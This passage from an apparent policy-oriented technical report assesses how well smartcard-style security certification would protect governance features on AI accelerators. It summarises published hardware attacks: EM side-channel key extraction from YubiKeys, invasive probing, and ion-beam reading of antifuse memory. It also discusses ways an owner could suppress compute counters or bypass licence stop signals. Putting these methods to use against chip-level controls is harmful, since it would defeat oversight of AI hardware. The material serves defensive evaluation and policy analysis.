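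Infineon's defence was to multiply the nonce by a random 32-bit number, called a mask, before the inversion, so that the divisions worked on a disguised value. But there are only about 4.3 billion 32-bit numbers, and a computer can try them all. Roche used a shortcut that needs roughly the square root of that many steps, about 65,000, and takes a few seconds. If the mask had been as long as the 256-bit nonce, removing it would have been as hard as finding the nonce from the public signature.

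### From a practice card to a YubiKey

A YubiKey does not let its user load a known key, so Roche first practised on the Feitian A22, a cheap programmable smartcard with a similar Infineon chip. He could load his own keys onto the card and make it verify signatures. Verification inverts a public number, and Infineon had left that inversion unmasked, so he could match the signals to divisions he already knew. The card served much the same purpose as an open sample, and anyone could buy one.

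Roche measured electromagnetic emission with a probe above the chip, without opening the chip's package. On the YubiKey, he recorded 200 signatures in about five minutes, chose the six easiest to analyse, and recovered the key from five of them. He estimates an attacker would need the device for less than an hour, including the time to open its plastic case, although he did not work out how to close the case neatly. The analysis took about 24 hours, mostly sorting signals by hand, and he expects better software could do it in under an hour.

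His basic equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. For the YubiKey he used a better oscilloscope that added about €30,000, but he is confident that the cheaper one would have been enough.

Roche carried out the full attack on the Feitian card and the YubiKey 5Ci. He confirmed the same leak on a newer Infineon chip, the Optiga Trust M, and saw signs of it on an Infineon trusted platform module (TPM). He concluded that the flaw affected every Infineon security chip running the company's elliptic-curve library, including those in all YubiKey 5 devices with firmware older than version 5.7. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) states that the company's iShield Key 1 series of login keys is also affected in firmware older than 3.35.0.

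Passports, cryptocurrency wallets and cars also use Infineon chips, but Roche did not test any of them. A product with an affected chip is not always vulnerable, because large card makers usually write their own cryptographic code. Some German identity cards contain the type of Infineon chip he attacked, but heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* reports that the cards are not vulnerable.

From 2010 to 2024, the chips and the flawed code went through about 80 certification evaluations. The TPMs were evaluated at AVA_VAN.4 and the other chips at AVA_VAN.5.

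### Scoring the attack

The score depends on how much of the work an attacker automates and on a few judgements about skill. The table below gives three versions of the score, each with identification points followed by exploitation points. Where a level is doubtful, the last column uses the one more favourable to the chip.

| Factor | Automated, with the cheaper oscilloscope | As Roche did it | Generous to the chip |
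|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 5 + 3 | 5 + 4 | 6 + 4 |
| Expertise | 5 + 2 | 5 + 4 | 7 + 6 |
| Knowledge | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Samples and package preparation | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Equipment | 1 + 2 | 3 + 4 | 3 + 4 |
| Open samples | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phase subtotals | 11 + 7 | 13 + 12 | 16 + 14 |
| Total | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Band | Basic | Moderate | Moderate |

Roche's project lasted two years with long breaks, so the first two columns are based on more than a month of work and the third on more than four months. Repeating the attack his way takes about a day or a little longer, which puts it at the "under one week" level. An automated version would take less than a day.

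Inventing the attack clearly needed an expert. ENISA lists cryptography, reverse engineering and side-channel analysis as separate fields, so an evaluator could argue for "multiple expert", although Roche did most of the work himself. For the repeat, the middle column is based on the assumption that sorting signals by hand also needs an expert, while the automated version needs only a proficient attacker. The last column again requires several experts, which is hard to justify if the second attacker has a complete script.

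The attack gets no points for knowledge of the design, because Roche worked it out from measurements and public information. It also gets none for the practice card, which was on public sale. The scores assume fewer than ten samples. Each tool in the basic set cost less than €10,000 and so counts as standard, but the better oscilloscope counts as specialised.

None of the totals reaches the 31 points required at AVA_VAN.5. The generous version is one point short, and an evaluator could add the missing point by assuming that the second attacker needs more than a week. But that would contradict Roche's timing and add to several assumptions that already favour the chip. TPMs need only 25 points, so the attack as Roche performed it would just meet their threshold, while the automated version would fall well below it.

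*Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes a partial check on the exploitation score. In late 2024, a team at the security company NCC Group had two weeks to reproduce the attack. It made its own probe from thin cable and captured the relevant signal, but ran out of time before it could recover a key. This suggests that the measuring equipment can be inexpensive. It also shows that repeating an attack from a published paper is harder than the table indicates, because ENISA's second attacker starts with a full script. Roche's software and reference recordings would probably have saved the team much of the remaining work.

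A YubiKey thief has to return the device before its owner notices, but someone attacking their own accelerators has no such deadline. If an attack this easy to repeat took two hours per chip, an attacker with one workbench could get through 300 chips in 25 days of continuous work.

### Patches and new certificates

Roche told Infineon, Yubico, Feitian and the German and French certification bodies about the flaw on 19 April 2024. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, was already replacing Infineon's library with its own and released the new firmware on 6 May. However, YubiKeys cannot receive firmware updates, so devices already sold stayed vulnerable. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) rates the flaw moderate, with a severity score of 4.9 out of 10.

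Infineon told Roche in July that it had a working fix, which lengthened the mask to match the nonce. According to *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2025), a set of slides from a March 2025 conference, the company had made no public statement. The slides list repaired library versions for three newer chip families and new firmware for the TPMs, but no fix for the oldest family, which includes the YubiKey's chip.

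On 3 July 2024, before the flaw became public, a chip in that oldest family received a new certificate that excluded all its cryptographic libraries. Infineon could still sell the chip as certified, but the certificate no longer covered the code that made its signatures. The German certification body, BSI, later issued three new certificates for TPMs with corrected software. BSI told heise online, for the article *EUCLEAK*, that it was still analysing other products and that manufacturers would tell their customers about updates where necessary.

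A product with a new certificate may still use the flawed code. One BSI certificate on the Common Criteria portal, valid until July 2030, covers four optional versions of the library. Roche's slides mark one of the four as repaired and the other three as affected. The accompanying guidance may restrict how card makers use the older versions, but a buyer would still need to find out which version is in the product.

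BSI has also recertified two other chip models from Roche's list under the EUCC, one in *Certification Report EUCC-3087-2025-12-0001* (2025) and the other in *Certification Report EUCC-3087-2026-04-0004* (2026).

### Did the evaluations fail?

One explanation is that the laboratories shared a blind spot. According to slides from CARDIS (2012), shared attack catalogues help determine what an evaluation contains and make evaluations more consistent. Laboratories may therefore consistently miss anything the catalogue omits. But this case is weaker evidence of a blind spot across laboratories than the figure of 80 evaluations suggests, because a single laboratory, Germany's TÜViT, carried out all of Infineon's chip evaluations, according to Roche. They covered 19 chip models, or about four evaluations per model, and repeat evaluations often reuse earlier results, so far fewer than 80 teams had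 looked at the code afresh. Card vendors' evaluations build on the chip's certificate and do not necessarily include another examination of the signature code.

An earlier attack on a different manufacturer's chips is better evidence of a wider problem. In slides from April 2025, Roche (2025) describes how he and three colleagues extracted an ECDSA key from Google's Titan login key, which contains an NXP chip. They used equipment costing about €12,000 and recorded signals for around six hours, having practised on an NXP smartcard certified at EAL5+. The two flaws were in different parts of the signature calculation, but together they show that evaluators missed practical attacks on signature code from two major suppliers.

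Evaluators had reason to look closely at modular inversion. Researchers had attacked the binary version of the algorithm since at least 2017. *MicroWalk* (2018), which presents an automated tool for finding leaks in software, reports that the inversion in Microsoft's ECDSA code had no constant-time protection. *Sleep Reveals the Nonce* (2026) describes a power attack on smartcards that also recovered part of the nonce from an inversion. Infineon evidently knew the calculation needed protection, since it added a mask.

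Experts outside the laboratories had underestimated the risk too. Roche quotes Aldaya, García and Brumley, who wrote in 2020 that the ordinary Euclidean algorithm was considered safe in this setting because nobody had published an attack on it. Roche noticed the leak in 2022, failed to exploit it in 2023 and gave up for several months. A laboratory with three person-months might have seen the same variation and decided it was harmless. But the evaluators' task should have been much easier, because they can read the source code, while Roche had to reconstruct the algorithm from electromagnetic signals.

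The opposite view is that certification worked as designed. An attacker still needed the device, specialist skill and equipment worth thousands of euros. NinjaLab advises people to keep using affected login keys because an affected key is safer than none, and GCVE's *CVE-2024-45678* (2024) recorded no known exploitation on the day the flaw became public. The certification bodies also helped coordinate the response.

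For these reasons, the flaw was not an emergency for most YubiKey owners, but the attack still falls short of the AVA_VAN.5 threshold even on generous assumptions. The scoring method can therefore identify the weakness once someone finds the attack. Evaluators failed earlier, by not finding the attack or not recognising that it was practical.

### Evaluating a product with no catalogue of attacks

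A laboratory testing its first AI accelerator would have much less experience to draw on than TÜViT had with smartcards. Large processors have received little physical testing. *Breaking ECDSA with Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks* (2025) reports that recent work on smartphones covered only hardware from before 2019 and that its team had to develop new methods for modern chips. A first accelerator evaluation that found no attack below 31 points would therefore be weaker evidence of tamper resistance than the same result for a bank card.

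Designers could still draw on the smartcard catalogue for an accelerator's root of trust, which does familiar jobs such as signing and checking firmware. GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025), written for a certification scheme covering chips in connected devices, is free for anyone to distribute, so designers outside JHAS could use it. Automated tools like MicroWalk could check all the signature code for secret-dependent timing, including parts that no published attack has yet targeted. Neither would reveal weaknesses that arise only from an accelerator's unusual hardware.

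A second laboratory, working without the first one's conclusions, would be another useful check. Programmable test chips for outside researchers would also help, since Roche needed the Feitian card to understand the YubiKey. These chips would help attackers too, but attackers may already be able to practise on a similar product.

Accelerator designers would also need a way to recover from a flaw discovered after sale. A firmware update can stop further leaks but cannot make a stolen identity key secret again. The verifier would have to stop trusting that key, and the chip would need a new one from a source the attacker had not compromised.

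## Invasive attacks: from a 2010 security chip to advanced-node dies

In 2010, Christopher Tarnovsky opened an Infineon security chip and read program code and stored data from it while it was running. Roche attacked a different Infineon chip and did not have to open it. Tarnovsky, a former US Army computer-security specialist, had his own consultancy, Flylogic, according to CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked*. Infineon used the same basic design as the chip he opened in TPMs for PCs, in Microsoft's Xbox 360 and in satellite television equipment.

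BSI (2009) had certified several chips in this family, the SLE 66 PE, less than three months before Tarnovsky presented his attack at the Black Hat security conference. The certificate included AVA_VLA.4, the older equivalent of AVA_VAN.5. TÜViT's evaluators had reviewed and confirmed earlier penetration tests, which included physical tampering with "highly sophisticated equipment". News reports name only the chip family, so Tarnovsky's chip may not have been one of the certified versions.

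### Six months of work, then seven hours a chip

Redmond Magazine's *Black Hat* (2010) gives the fullest account. Tarnovsky bought chips in bulk for pennies apiece and took some apart, photographing each layer to plan a route through an intact chip. Breaking the protective mesh would have made the chip disable itself, so he used a focused ion beam to bridge the mesh wires and open holes 3 micrometres wide. He then placed needles on the wires that carried instructions to the processor core. The chip encrypted its memory, but the core could only run decrypted instructions, so he could read them there.

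Redmond Magazine and CBS News both report that the work took six months. Wilson (2010), in *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip*, gives about nine. Tarnovsky told Wilson that he went through "many chips and many needles", but none of the accounts gives the number of chips. He also told Wilson that microscope time cost $350 an hour. He estimated that doing the same work commercially would cost about $200,000. Once he had the technique, he could get into another chip in six or seven hours.

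The table below scores the attack with today's points. The middle column uses the most natural level for each factor. Where a level is in doubt, one of the other two columns uses a level less favourable to the chip, and the other uses a more favourable one.

| Factor | Strict | Middle | Generous to the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 5 + 3 | 6 + 3 | 6 + 3 |
| Expertise | 5 + 4 | 5 + 4 | 7 + 4 |
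| Knowledge | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Number of samples | 1 + 0 | 2 + 0 | 3 + 0 |
| Equipment | 3 + 4 | 5 + 6 | 7 + 6 |
| Open samples | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phase subtotals | 14 + 11 | 18 + 13 | 23 + 13 |
| Total | 25 | 31 | 36 |
| Band | Moderate | High | High |

Both reported durations exceed four months, which earns 6 points. But Tarnovsky told Wilson that the work took so long mainly because he was learning how to do it, so a strict evaluator might credit less time. The points for samples are based on guesses at what "many" means. In the strict column, the ion beam machine counts as specialised equipment because attackers can rent one. In the generous column, an electron microscope counts as a second bespoke tool, and reverse engineering and hardware manipulation count as separate fields of expertise.

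On the middle reading, the chip reaches the AVA_VAN.5 threshold exactly, even though Tarnovsky extracted its secrets. A pass at that level means only that the attack takes substantial resources. This fits Infineon's statement to CBS News that it had known this type of attack was possible when it tested the chips, and that independent tests had found the attack would take so much skill that few users were at risk. Unlike the attacker in Lomne's probing example, Tarnovsky had no secret design files and spent months studying the chip instead.

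An Infineon vice president called the risk manageable because "you are just attacking one computer". That is fair for a PC owner, but less so for a government worried about smuggled accelerators. At seven hours each, attacking 300 chips would take 88 days of continuous work. Even if all that time were spent on a microscope at $350 an hour, it would cost about $735,000, while 300 Blackwells cost at least $9 million. This comparison assumes that an accelerator would be as easy to probe as a 2010 security chip, which there are good reasons to doubt.

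### What the laboratory tools can do

Most of the tools for invasive attacks come from the work chip makers do to find out why some of their own chips fail, which requires seeing inside them. *Roadmap for focused ion beam technologies* (2023) describes the industry's use of ion beams since the 1980s to repair the masks used to print chips. Engineers also use the beams to rewire faulty prototypes, which is much the same job as bypassing a security mesh.

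Ion beams can be very fine. According to the *Roadmap*, neon beams have cut trenches as narrow as 14 nanometres. Depth is harder, because a deep hole also has to be wide. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) describes this limit with the aspect ratio, which is the depth of the hole divided by its diameter. With an aspect ratio of 10, reaching a wire 1 micrometre down takes a hole 100 nanometres across. In a 5-nanometre chip, the closest wires repeat about every 30 nanometres, so a hole that wide would damage about three of them on each layer where they run that close together. (The "5 nanometres" is the name of a manufacturing generation and does not measure any particular part of the chip.)

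A microprobing needle picks up the exact signal on a wire, but an attacker can probe only a few points at a time and has to know which wires to probe. Tarnovsky's needles were less than a micrometre across, still many times wider than the smallest wires in a modern chip. Failure-analysis laboratories now use much finer probes inside an electron microscope, a technique called nanoprobing.

Electron microscopes can image far smaller structures than light microscopes can, but the analyst usually has to strip away layers to see the ones below, which destroys the sample. The images may also not show the data, because some memories store a bit as a break in an insulating film about a nanometre thick, which is too thin for an ordinary scanning electron microscope to resolve.

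Optical probing can read transistors through the back of the die because silicon is transparent to near-infrared light. Without cutting any wires, the attacker shines a laser through the silicon and measures how the reflection changes with the circuit's state. *Chypnosis* (2025) used a commercial failure-analysis microscope to do this on a 28-nanometre programmable chip. The researchers chose a chip in a flip-chip package, where the die sits face down and its back is accessible. Large accelerators also use flip-chip mounting.

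The wavelength of the light limits how much detail an optical probe can pick out. The smallest spot is roughly

*d* = *λ* / (2 × *NA*)

where *λ* is the wavelength and *NA*, the numerical aperture, measures how sharply the lens can focus. For a lens pressed against silicon, *NA* cannot exceed about 3.5. The microscope in *Chypnosis* used light of 1,300 nanometres, which gives a best possible spot of about 190 nanometres. Transistor gates in a 5-nanometre chip are about 50 nanometres apart, so the spot would cover three or four of them and mix their signals.

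### Reading the RP2350's permanent memory

The best recent measurements come from an attack on the RP2350, a cheap Raspberry Pi microcontroller made on an older, 40-nanometre process. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack. The team, from the security company IOActive, entered it in a competition run by Raspberry Pi.

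The RP2350 keeps its keys in antifuses, memory that the user can write only once. Each cell starts as an insulator, and writing a 1 punches a tiny conducting path through it. Suppliers had described the contents as "virtually impossible" to detect because the path is too small to see. A transmission electron microscope could read them, but slowly. One laboratory quoted a little over $3,000 per specimen to Zonenberg and colleagues, who estimated that reading a 256-bit key would cost more than half a million dollars.

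A much cheaper method uses an ion beam to detect the electrical effect of the break. The beam deposits charge on the exposed cells as it scans them. The charge drains away through written cells but builds up on blank ones, so written and blank cells differ clearly in brightness.

The team needed two test chips and about three days to work out how the memory was arranged. After that, they needed only one target chip, a day of preparation and a few hours on the ion beam machine. In a test, they read one of the memory's 24 sections in about an hour, not counting preparation. At that rate, reading the whole memory would take about a day.

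A focused ion beam (FIB) machine costs several hundred thousand dollars, but a university laboratory may rent one out for around $200 an hour, or about twice that with a trained operator. Reading all 24 sections would therefore cost just under $10,000, and a single key would cost less. Zonenberg and colleagues wrote in their conference slides that "a few k$ of FIB time goes a long way". Their method cut the cost of obtaining a key roughly a hundredfold, even though the chip's design had not changed.

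Cells share contacts in pairs, so the image shows only whether at least one cell in each pair holds a 1. If the second cell is blank, as it often will be when a page of memory holds a single key, the attacker recovers everything. A developer can block the basic attack by storing the opposite bit in the second cell, because every pair then contains a 1 and all the pairs look alike. Zonenberg and colleagues expect that someone will eventually read the two cells separately.

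The RP2350 has no smartcard certificate, but comparing this attack's score with Tarnovsky's is still useful. Suppose the team took less than a month in all. With an expert in both phases and fewer than ten chips, the attack scores 23 points if the ion beam machine counts as specialised and 27 if it counts as bespoke. A longer development period would add 2 points, for a maximum of 29. So this memory would fail at AVA_VAN.5 if it held an unprotected key, unless other defences made the attack harder.

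### Smaller transistors and power wiring on the back

Blackwell is made with TSMC's 5-nanometre family of processes, and Rubin with its 3-nanometre process. An attacker working from the front of such a chip must get through a thick stack of wiring. *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data* (2026) reports that most high-performance chips will have more than ten metal layers on the front. Most of the local wiring is on the lowest layers, and flip-chip mounting turns the whole stack towards the package. An industry roadmap from ASM International, a professional society for materials engineers, adds that complex packages make it hard to prepare one die without damaging its neighbours, which in an accelerator include the HBM.

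The back of the die has been easier to attack than the front, but chip makers are starting to block access to it. Until recently, power and signal wires shared the front of the die. In the newest processes, the power wires run across the back, and this metal blocks the light that optical probing depends on. *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points* states that laser probing and photon emission, which detects the faint light from switching transistors, will no longer work on these chips. *Die-Level Defect Localization of Super Power Rail Using Dynamic Lock-In Thermography* reports the same problem with A16, TSMC's first process with power wiring on the back.

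Chipmakers added this wiring to reduce voltage loss and free space for signals, not for security, so accelerator designers will probably adopt it anyway. Semiconductor Engineering's *Backside Power Delivery Creates Fab Tool, Thermal Dissipation Barriers* reports that Intel has its version in production and that Samsung plans one for its 2-nanometre process. TSMC's paper on A16, listed in VLSI Symposium's *2026 IEEE Symposium on VLSI Technology Images and Captions* (2026), presents the process as meant for AI and high-performance computing. But Blackwell and Rubin both use earlier TSMC processes, so light can still enter through the backs of those chips, and governance features on them could not rely on this wiring to obstruct it.

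### How far the toolmakers have caught up

Manufacturers cannot sell chips they cannot debug, so they have to find ways around the same obstacles. *Comprehensive Fault Isolation Technologies for the Gate-All-Around Transistor and Backside Power Delivery* (Senger, Posada et al., 2025) describes a new set of methods Intel built for chips with power wiring on the back. The methods combine newer probes with better sample preparation and electrical diagnosis.

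Electron beams are the main replacement for light. *High Spatial and Energy Resolution Fault Isolation by Electron Beam Probing* (2020) reports that a machine built inside Intel could distinguish individual transistor fins and contacts on then-current processes. At the end of 2025, engineers from TSMC and the toolmaker Thermo Fisher presented electron-beam probing of an A16 device (Ke, Tsai and Lin, *Failure Analysis of a 2nm device with BSPDN Architecture*, 2025). But the beam needs a clear line of sight, so someone usually has to cut an access hole first, and a crowded chip may have few places for one.

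Analysts have also used nanoprobing on advanced 2-nanometre chips. *SEM-based Nanoprobing and Active Voltage Contrast in Advanced GAA Device FA* presents three cases in which they located faults, one in the circuits around a memory, one in a chain of 100 logic gates and one in a frequency divider. These cases don't show how often nanoprobing succeeds, because engineers tend to publish the ones that worked.

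Other teams look for heat, which passes through the metal on the back when light cannot. The A16 thermography study located defects in several devices this way, and *Effective Fault Isolation Beyond 2nm Programmable Logic by Dynamic ELITE* (2025) did so in 2-nanometre programmable logic. Finding a hot spot is easier than reading a key, because a fault keeps giving off heat in one place, while a key is a pattern of hundreds of bits.

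No published invasive attack appears to have extracted a key from a finished chip at 5 nanometres or below, so nobody has measured a success rate. The 2026 survey *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* still calls future attacks on AI systems built from several dies "equally realistic and concerning". It bases this on physical attacks against language models running on ordinary chips, which is fairly weak evidence about invasive attacks on a large accelerator.

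### Would small features protect an accelerator?

The failure-analysis results show what the tools can do for someone with the manufacturer's help. The engineers have the layout, and they can put the chip into test modes and run whatever pattern makes the fault easiest to find. *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points* uses the chip's built-in test features and simulations to choose where to cut. An outsider would have to steal this information or reconstruct it from a die with more than 100 billion transistors.

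The rating table has no row for the size of a chip's features. Small features earn points only if they make the attack slower or require more skill or better tools. If an attack like Tarnovsky's on a modern chip took weeks per chip instead of hours, and both phases needed several experts and several bespoke machines, the middle score would rise from 31 to 42. Seven of the 11 extra points depend on the repeat attack also being harder, or on the second attacker needing the same range of machines, and a good script could remove some of those seven.

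Renting equipment helps attackers less against the newest chips than against the RP2350. Zonenberg and colleagues used an older type of ion beam machine that many universities own, but few laboratories have the latest electron-beam probers. ENISA notes that only a few experienced people can operate bespoke equipment well, and that chip manufacturers control most of the second-hand market. These limits would stop many smugglers, but a state with its own advanced chip industry already has failure-analysis laboratories and staff.

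An attacker also doesn't have to target the smallest features. Antifuse cells must withstand programming pulses of 6 volts or more, so they cannot shrink as far as ordinary logic, and their regular layout makes them easy to find. Zonenberg and colleagues believe their technique applies to many antifuse memories across different manufacturers and processes, though they tested it on only one. They advise designers to assume that an attacker can read any memory on a chip, and to encrypt stored keys using circuits scattered through the rest of the logic, so that the attacker would also have to find those circuits among millions of gates.

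The usefulness of an invasive attack depends heavily on whether the chip has to survive. The RP2350 attack destroys its target, and an owner who wants to use an accelerator in secret gains nothing by destroying it to get its identity key. Destructive reading makes more sense for a secret that many chips share, such as a firmware key. It could also help someone impersonate a single genuine chip, for example to receive confidential data meant for it. Giving each chip its own keys, as Zonenberg and colleagues recommend, removes most of the reward for destroying one.

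Someone trying to unlock a warehouse of accelerators would need a less destructive attack. Tarnovsky's chips kept working while he probed them, but they only had to run under a microscope at a fraction of a watt. An accelerator would have to run under its cooler again at about 1,000 watts, possibly for years, with holes in its wiring or a die thinned from the back. Nobody appears to have published a test of this.

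## Certifying a secure subsystem inside a large system-on-chip

Makers of large chips rarely try to certify the whole chip at AVA_VAN.5, but some build a small secure element into the die and certify only that. A phone's main processor, for example, is a system-on-chip (SoC), which combines general-purpose cores, graphics and many other functions on one die. It can store the keys for payments or SIM functions in a separate certified block. An accelerator could store its identity key the same way. Its designers would still have to make the rest of the chip act on the block's output, and the block's certificate does not cover that.

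### A template for secure blocks

In the Common Criteria, a protection profile is a template for the security targets of one type of product. Smartcard chips have had PP-0084 since 2014, but it describes a standalone chip. SoC makers had no equivalent, which webinar slides from the trade association Eurosmart (2023) call a major barrier to adoption. Eurosmart addressed this with PP-0117. The first version, Eurosmart's *Secure Sub-System in System-on-Chip (3S in SoC) Protection Profile* (2022), lists 17 companies as its developers, including Qualcomm, Infineon, Samsung and several evaluation laboratories. One of these laboratories, Brightsight, is now part of SGS, which evaluated the profile.

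Eurosmart's *Secure Sub-System in System-on-Chip (3S in SoC) Protection Profile* (2023) defines the target of evaluation (TOE) as a block isolated from the rest of the SoC, with its own processor, memory, random number generator and monitoring circuits. The profile requires at least EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5, so a conforming block has to meet the same 31-point threshold as a bank card. BSI (2023) certified the current version of the profile in December 2023, for ten years.

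The block's developer normally supplies it as a hard macro, a finished layout that the SoC designer places on the die unchanged. The profile treats the SoC designer as a user of the block. The laboratory checks the integration instructions but does not evaluate the development of the SoC.

A developer can reuse the block in another SoC if the interfaces stay the same and the same factories make it on the same process. Those conditions would be hard for accelerators to meet. Nvidia's move from a 5-nanometre process for Blackwell to a 3-nanometre process for Rubin would have required a new layout and a new evaluation.

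Sharing a die with a large SoC also changes how the secure subsystem can be attacked. An attacker may be able to disturb the subsystem by manipulating the SoC's power management, or reach it through the SoC's test interfaces. The SoC's activity adds electrical noise to power measurements, but Eurosmart warns that this may only make an attack harder and does not prevent it. An accelerator drawing 1,000 watts would make far more noise than a phone chip, but its designers would need to measure the effect on attacks before claiming any rating points for it.

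Encryption and signatures can stop an owner from reading or altering data stored in memory outside the block, but the owner could still copy the encrypted data and write it back a month later. The old data would still have valid signatures. If an accelerator records its work in external memory, the owner could use this method to return the record to an earlier state. The profile therefore requires a block that uses such memory to check freshness, which means detecting when someone has restored an earlier version. One way is to keep a counter inside the block and bind each stored version to the counter's current value.

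PP-0117 assumes that the secure block is in one place on the chip. If a developer spreads its parts across the SoC, the security target has to describe the arrangement and add its own requirements. The profile would therefore be of little help to designers who want licence-checking circuits throughout an accelerator die.

### Qualcomm's block in a 3-nanometre phone chip

Qualcomm's Secure Processor Unit SPU300, certified in January 2026, is a secure subsystem inside the SM8850 phone processor. The certificate calls the processor Snapdragon 8 Gen 5, but Qualcomm's own document is titled *Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5*, so the part number is the more reliable identifier. Blackwood's *Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5* reports that TSMC makes the processor on its N3P process, which belongs to the same 3-nanometre generation as the process used for Rubin. A secure subsystem can therefore earn an AVA_VAN.5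 certificate even on a chip made with an advanced process.

Qualcomm helped write PP-0117, but its public security target (Qualcomm, 2026) claims conformity with the older PP-0084. Qualcomm argues that the block is self-sufficient because the rest of the SoC supplies only memory, power and connections. In effect, the evaluation treats the block as a smartcard and the rest of the phone as the card reader.

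The boundary encloses a processor, working memory, permanent boot code and a separate unit that holds keys and does the cryptography. The enclosed processor can instruct this unit to use a key but normally cannot read the key itself. The boundary also encloses timers, sensors for voltage, temperature, clock frequency and light, and fuses that store secrets, some of which are encrypted. An always-on section contains part of the circuit that detects replayed data.

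Qualcomm assumes that the phone's external memory offers no protection. The block's software sits in ordinary flash storage, encrypted and signed, and the boot code verifies and decrypts it at each start. Rollback counters stop the block from loading older versions of its software. The block encrypts and authenticates the data it stores outside, with a different key for each application, and checks that nobody has replayed an old copy.

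The certificate leaves out several things a buyer might expect it to cover:

- The rest of the SoC, including its main processors and operating system.
- The external memory chips.
- Applications that run on the block, such as Android's StrongBox key store.
- The block's post-quantum signature functions, which are present in the product.

In *Qualcomm Secure Processor Unit SPU300*, the certification report for the Dutch body TrustCB, Mujal (2026) adds that some supported key sizes are too weak for AVA_VAN.5. A customer could therefore choose a key size that falls below the certified level.

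The Delft laboratory of Keysight's Riscure unit spent 40.4 weeks on testing, about three times ENISA's guideline of three person-months, although the total may include work other than attacks. It found no exploitable vulnerability. Fault attacks took 45% of the penetration-testing time and side channels took 54%, which left about 1% for everything else, including physical probing and software attacks. The evaluators may have concluded from the design that probing a 3-nanometre chip would score well above 31 points, but the certificate is much stronger evidence of resistance to fault and side-channel attacks than of resistance to probing with a focused ion beam.

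The full technical report is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how close any attack came to the threshold. Experience with earlier models did not officially shorten the evaluation. BSI's *Qualcomm Secure Processing Unit SPU230* (2023) records a certificate for an older block in this line, but Mujal reports that the evaluators of the SPU300 reused only audits of development and production sites. An accelerator maker that released a new generation every year or two should expect to pay for a fresh evaluation each time.

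### Building on an existing certificate

The layered certification used for smartcards, called composite evaluation, also works for a block inside an SoC. Suppose a bank wants to certify a payment application that runs on Qualcomm's block. The laboratory that tested the block has already written a report for the next evaluators, separate from the confidential one, with the details they must take into account. They can rely on the earlier hardware evaluation and concentrate on the application and how it uses the block.

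The certification result holds only if the application follows the block's security guidance, and Mujal notes that some defences depend on this. A program that copied a key into unprotected memory would lose the hardware's protection, and Eurosmart concedes that a block cannot stop malicious software from misusing its own data. Reuse can also spread a mistake, as happened when other companies built certified chips with Infineon's flawed signature code into their products.

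An accelerator maker could use the same procedure for a licence-checking program. The composite certificate would cover the program, but not the circuits elsewhere on the die that are supposed to stop the processor when the check fails. Including them would mean defining a larger TOE and evaluating everything inside it.

### Counters and licence checks outside the boundary

The proposed governance functions differ in how much of their work a certified block could do.

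| Function | Part a certified block could protect | Part that would stay outside |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The identity key and the signature | Some of the firmware that the signed statement describes |
| Location check | The key that signs the reply | The network and the server that times the reply |
| Count of computing work | The stored number | The circuits that detect and report the work |
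| Offline licence | The licence check and its counter | The circuits that allow or stop computation |

Location checks fit this division well because the owner has no access to the server that times the reply, and the server can reject a chip that doesn't answer. Bank cards have a similar advantage, since a bank can decline a payment when the card's response is wrong.

A count of computing work is harder to protect. A secure block can store the count safely and prevent it from being lowered, but it can only count work that other circuits report. If the owner suppresses half of those reports, the block will produce a validly signed statement of half the true total.

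Offline licences depend even more on the rest of the chip. The block might correctly detect that a licence has expired and send a stop signal, but the owner could still attack the wire that carries the signal or the circuit that receives it, even if the block met every requirement in its security target. A certified key store therefore cannot guarantee that circuits outside it will act on a counter or a licence check.

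Two older attacks, both cited in GlobalPlatform's catalogue for PSA Certified, show how this can happen around security chips that work as designed. In 2010, Steven Murdoch and colleagues at Cambridge placed a device between a bank card and a shop terminal. The device signalled to the terminal that the PIN was correct, whatever the thief typed, while the card never received a PIN to check. In 2021, the security company Dolos Group obtained a laptop's disk key by listening to the connection between its TPM and processor.

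Both attacks used connections outside the chip, which are easy to reach. On an accelerator, the connection between the secure block and the computing circuits could run entirely within one die, so an attacker would have to find it among billions of transistors or disturb it with a fault. That would raise the score, perhaps by a lot, but nobody would know by how much unless a laboratory attacked that connection. An evaluation with the same boundary as Qualcomm's would not cover the connection.

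An owner might also try to prevent the block from running. Qualcomm's block cannot boot until the phone's ordinary operating system is present, and its security target does not list deliberately keeping the block switched off as a threat. A phone owner has little reason to do this, since payments and stored keys would stop working, but the owner of an unlicensed accelerator might have a strong reason. To counter this, the computing circuits would have to stop working unless they received a fresh signal from the block, and the mechanism that stops them would again be outside the certified boundary.

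Designers could make the block harder to bypass by storing something the accelerator needs in it, such as the key that decrypts its firmware. A chip without a valid licence would then have no usable firmware. However, the firmware has to leave the block unencrypted before the computing circuits can run it. If every chip of a model runs the same code, an attacker who captures one copy may be able to load it into others, unless those chips also require the block's approval.

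Expiry dates also require the chip to keep track of time. Qualcomm's block has its own timers, but it also receives time information from a power manager outside the boundary, and a battery monitor signals when power is lost. A regularly charged phone can keep an always-on circuit running for years. An accelerator may spend months on a shelf without power, so it would need a backup battery, a trusted source of time when it restarts, or a licence measured in operations instead of days.

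### GlobalPlatform's objections to the smartcard method

Even if designers settled the boundary, the points table might not suit the subsystem inside it. O'Donoghue, who chairs GlobalPlatform's group of attack experts, set out the objections in May 2026. The JHAS method focuses on smartcards and physical attacks, especially fault injection, because the software on a card is fairly simple. Connected devices run much more code, and their makers generally worry more about remote attacks. The rows for samples and package preparation add no points when the attacker never touches the device.

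O'Donoghue also points to differences in what an attacker gains. Smartcards often hold a key shared by a whole class of devices, while many SoCs each have their own key, so extracting one key compromises only that device unless the attack is easy to repeat on others. Makers can also usually patch connected devices.

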